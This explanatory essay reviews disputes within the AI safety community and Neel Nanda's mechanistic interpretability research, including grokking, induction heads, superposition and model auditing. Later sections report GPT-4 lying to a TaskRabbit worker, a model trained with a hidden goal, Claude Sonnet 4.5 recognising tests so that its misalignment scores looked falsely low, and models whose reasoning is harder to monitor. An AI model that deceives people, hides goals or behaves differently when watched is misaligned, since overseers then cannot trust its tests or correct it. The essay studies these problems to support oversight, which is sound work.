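In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts, including Krueger, and asked what big mistakes their community had made. They reached no consensus. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract theory and eight found it too insular. Four said that some of its members pushed views that were too extreme or weird. But five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, given that worries about safety had helped to inspire all three. Three complained that safety researchers were too close to these companies, and three that the community had underestimated policy and the public. (The interviews were loosely structured and not everybody discussed every topic, so these are minimum numbers.)

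Some of these complaints are hard to satisfy together. Researchers who want less theory need capable models to experiment on, and companies have the best ones. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university can afford. So an obvious way to do less abstract research is to work at a company or stay on good terms with one, which other interviewees objected to. University researchers are more independent but often have worse access to models, although some company employees say their own access is little better.

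People disagree in a similar way about tone. Those who fear looking extreme want the community to be credible to officials and other scientists, and three of McLean's interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause. Those who think the community neglected the public want it to be more direct. Krueger told McLean that the community was too scared of phrases like "AI might take over". Much of this comes from a disagreement about whether the hard part is technical or a matter of incentives. Friends inside the companies can get good technical methods adopted, but they are poorly placed to challenge their employers if the problem is incentives.

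Krueger wants both closer ties with academics and blunter warnings, so the complaints don't divide people neatly into two camps. The May 2023 statement is decent evidence that these goals are compatible.

The worry about insularity has since extended to funding and personal ties. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends or partners at the AI companies. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith. That doesn't prevent groupthink, however. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, have pointed out that a small, overlapping group of researchers writes most of the papers and may be too ready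 to see rogue behaviour.

### The case for the early work

The best defence of the early movement is that it took powerful AI seriously when most experts didn't. One commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled finding a report's forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrous. The commenter now thinks that the safety community was right about AI progress and, if anything, underestimated its speed. That record is a good reason to listen to the community, though, as the commenter acknowledged, being right about progress doesn't make it right about danger.

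The abstract theory also looks more reasonable in context. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told McLean that people did much of this work before they had highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now favours experiments. Researchers could have run some earlier, on narrower systems such as Go programs. It's also a bit unfair to blame people for building their own forums when people in the established ones thought their subject was silly.

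Another commenter on the same post doubted that the movement had made much difference, since companies have commercial reasons to study how their models work. Krueger's argument may partly answer this, because companies will pay for research that makes their products useful but have much less reason to pay for extra safety that mostly benefits everyone else.

But if the movement did have influence, it also shares responsibility for the bad results. In a discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one commenter cited the view that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had made the world's situation significantly worse. Defenders can't easily credit early advocates with putting safety on the agenda while denying that they had anything to do with the companies their ideas helped inspire.

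### The dispute in 2026

The argument has moved towards how openly to confront the companies. *What just happened* faults the community for being afraid to criticise powerful people in public, and for giving Altman and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic's Dario Amodei the benefit of the doubt for years. Krueger has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's safety policy. He thinks most people understood the company to be promising not to release dangerous systems, even if it first said publicly that it had changed its mind.

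Krueger now runs Evitable, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. In September 2026 he warned that slowing AI development alone would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time' if AI slowdown doesn't go far enough*).

Others have reached the same view about the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may be able to achieve its goals only with a broader base. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, rejects advice to talk to politicians about current issues instead of extinction. By February his campaign group, ControlAI, had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 had backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician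 than passing a law, but these numbers make it harder to argue that talk of extinction puts lawmakers off.

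## Neel Nanda on understanding what happens inside AI models

Neel Nanda spoke about mechanistic interpretability, a technical field that was still very small in 2023. He had worked on it at Anthropic under Chris Olah, whose research on image models drew him to the subject, and he now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He used the talk partly to promote his list of 200 open problems, and he urged people in the audience to pick one that sounded fun and start.

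Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good. Anyone with full access to the model can read these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them mean. Nanda hypothesized that they contain algorithms that people can understand. He compared finding these algorithms to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Training rewards good answers, not readable workings, so it isn't obvious that this should be possible. Nanda thought that most machine learning researchers considered the project doomed.

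Nanda cared about understanding what happens inside models mainly because of the problem that Garfinkel called deceptive alignment. An honest model can give the same answers as one that tells people what they want to hear, but testers might be able to distinguish the two if they could see how each model reaches its answers.

### Adding numbers by rotation

Nanda's best evidence for the hypothesis came from a very small model that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the number after 112 is 0, so 100 + 50 = 150 − 113 = 37.

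In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny network of the same type as those behind ChatGPT) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 70%, so it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it abruptly became almost perfect on the unseen pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

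Nanda worked out what the model had learned by studying its parameters. The model represents each number as a rotation. In the simplest version, 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113 of a turn. Adding them gives 150/113 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 37/113 because a full turn returns to the starting point.

The model stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

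cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w, which sets how fast the rotation goes, is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. A similar identity gives the sine. The model then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)). For 100 + 50, the answer 37 makes a+b−c equal to 113. Multiplying 113 by w gives a whole number of turns, so 37 gets the highest possible score of 1.

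A single slow rotation would barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. The model instead adds up five faster rotations, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the model's calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the model much worse. Removing everything except those five cut its error by 70%, because the rest had been slightly harmful noise. A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test.

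The explanation also accounts for the sudden improvement. The model memorised its examples during roughly the first 1,400 passes. Between then and about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation algorithm, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up that Nanda co-wrote, explains that the memorised answers were adding noise that drowned out the general ones. The training process also penalised large parameters, and the rotation algorithm needs smaller ones than memorisation does, so the penalty eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that.

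The test scores barely changed for thousands of passes and then jumped, but measuring the five frequencies would have shown steady progress. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability that seems to appear overnight might also have been forming for some time. But these measurements aren't yet a warning system, because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished algorithm before they knew what to measure, and they still couldn't predict when the jump would come.

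The result may not apply to other networks that do addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same sums.

### Induction heads and superposition

Nanda's next example came from language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word. Suppose an article has mentioned "Neel Nanda" three times and the latest word is "Neel". The obvious guess for the next word is "Nanda", even if his name never appeared in the model's training data.

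This prediction takes two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Nanda" carries a record of "Neel". When "Neel" comes up again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word with that record and makes "Nanda" more likely to be predicted next. A model with one layer can't do this, because the induction head uses the first head's output.

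The rule works even on random sequences of words, so the model can't be relying on a memorised table of which words go together. Nanda used this to answer people who call language models "stochastic parrots" that learn only statistical correlations. The result refutes the strictest version of that claim, though copying a name is much simpler than understanding an article.

He also thought that induction heads were a large part of why language models get better at prediction as they read more of a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, studied 34 models and found that this ability improves abruptly early in training, just as induction heads form. The causal evidence is strong for small models and includes experiments that removed heads, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter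 for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads are distinct from, but correlated with, "function vector" heads, which carry a compact description of the task at hand, so some of the effect attributed to induction heads may come from other heads.

Researchers had also hoped that each neuron, the basic unit of a network, would correspond to one feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French". Often it doesn't. Nanda showed a neuron that responded to pictures of poetry and also to dice and card games. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that models store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

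For example, two neurons can store three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, so a model that ignores negative readings recovers A perfectly. When A and B are both present, each reads only 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel out and the model recovers none of them. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as the millions of rare facts that each help a little in predicting text. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a huge number of directions that hardly interfere with one another.

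In 2023 there was little direct evidence of superposition in real language models. Nanda discussed a paper he had published with Wes Gurnee about three weeks earlier. The paper described several neurons that were each mediocre at detecting the phrase "Social Security", but adding three of them together made a very good detector.

### Tracing a fact and a name

A simple way to find out what a component does is to set it to zero and see what breaks. But if the rest of the model relies on a neuron always having the value 5, setting it to zero will break things even if the neuron carries no information about the task.

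Activation patching is more precise. For example, the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" both call for a city, in English, starting with a capital letter, so they differ only in the landmark. A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activations in one part of the model with the recorded ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

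Nanda recommended measuring the effect of patching by the logarithm of the probability, because the probability itself can make an important part of the model look negligible. Suppose "Paris" starts with a probability of 0.01% and three parts of the model each multiply its odds by ten. Patching one part raises the probability to only 0.1%, but patching all three raises it to about 9%. On a logarithmic scale, each part makes a similar difference.

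The most ambitious use of such methods by 2023 was on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. If a text mentions Mary and John going to a shop together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

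Wang and colleagues then disabled all the name movers at once, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of this work had taken over. These backup heads may exist because training randomly switches off parts of the network, so having backups improves performance. They make simple deletion tests unreliable, since a researcher who deletes a crucial head and sees little change could easily conclude that it doesn't matter.

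The 26 heads on their own achieved 87% of the full model's performance. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the 26-head circuit and the full model differently, and the worst gap they found was nearly as large as the whole effect. So the explanation was good enough to reproduce the behaviour but missed a lot of what the model could do when damaged. It did help them to fool the model. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" makes both names repeat, and with additions like this the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. (They admitted that somebody could have found this trick without the circuit.)

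Nanda wanted to test new methods on well-understood circuits like this one, since a method that gets a known answer wrong shouldn't be trusted much elsewhere. He thought the field had about five such cases and wanted at least 20. Researchers still use this one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose its task partly so that it could compare its findings with the known circuit. But the circuit is now too well known for some purposes, such as testing AI agents, which may appear to discover it when they have only read about it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 recites the main parts of the circuit, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

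### Auditing a model that passes every test

Nanda was most interested in using this work to audit AI systems. Suppose a company has built a system about as capable as a person and is keeping it inside the lab. The system behaves well in every test, including tests that appear to give it a chance to gain power. Nanda didn't know what the company should do next. It could test for longer, but he thought it unreasonable to say that nobody should ever release such a system, and a less careful developer would eventually release one anyway. He also wasn't comfortable with releasing the system if it might just be very good at saying the right things. An audit of its internal workings could give the company evidence that the system's answers can't provide.

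He illustrated the problem with a test in which GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The example is weaker than his argument. An audit is most valuable when nobody already knows the truth, but anyone who knew the worker was dealing with a machine could see the lie in the text.

Nanda hoped that researchers could also use successful audits to check whether their alignment methods were working, and to give sceptics hard evidence of misalignment if it existed. He also suggested that people who rate a model's answers might one day rate its reasons too, but he called this idea "sketchy" because the more developers train a model to satisfy an interpretability tool, the more likely the tool is to stop working.

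"We're just not very good at mechanistic interpretability", Nanda said, and he thought nearly all of these plans depended on getting better at it. He also warned that researchers easily become attached to a beautiful explanation when the model is doing something boring, and advised them to find collaborators who would point this out. One of his own projects later turned out to be an example. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, he said that he had begun *A Toy Model of Universality* with a hypothesis and found what looked like really good evidence for it, but that follow-up work found parts of it were wrong.

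### What became of the hopes

The hope of understanding a whole model has shrunk the most. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". Even a trivial question involves many processes at once. A model asked which sport Michael Jordan plays may look up the fact, but "basketball" may also become more likely because of the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features that superposition mixes together, give only a noisy and partial list of those features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that Nanda co-wrote, found that researchers still needed better ways to break networks into meaningful parts, describe those parts and check the descriptions.

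In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

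Work with more modest goals has gone better. Nanda came around to probes, simple statistical formulas that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect whether a particular concept is present. He and his colleagues found that probes could detect harmful requests about 99.9% of the time, including requests that used new tricks to get past the model's refusals. He warned that this sounds more impressive than it is, because the probes detected harmful intent in the user, which is much easier than detecting it in the model, and nobody had yet tried very hard to fool them. But probes need little enough computation to run every time somebody uses a model.

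Researchers can also explain some odd behaviour in commercial models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to a single feature connected with refusal, which kept the model's attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. They presented these findings as preliminary, and choosing between two letters is about the simplest way to withhold an answer.

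Auditing has had some success. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. The team that could only chat with the model failed, according to a summary of the research in the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. This supports Nanda's belief that outputs alone may not be enough. But analysing the training data was also among the most effective methods, and a goal that researchers plant through special documents is probably easier to trace than one that emerges by accident.

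*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a stronger case, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misalignment on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. That figure is rough, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things too. Still, by looking inside the model, researchers found that the test results had been falsely reassuring. This is very close to what Nanda had hoped for in 2023.

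The need for such methods is growing. Developers now learn a lot from the reasoning that models write down before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. One response is the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the unwritten intermediate steps.

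Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the deception could be in a part researchers don't understand. He doesn't think any other method can guarantee it either, so he favours combining several imperfect ones. In London he described a highly capable system that deliberately deceives its developers and passes all their tests. Interpretability hasn't been tested on such a system. A fair test would need a model that nobody had deliberately made deceptive, and an independent way to confirm that it was.
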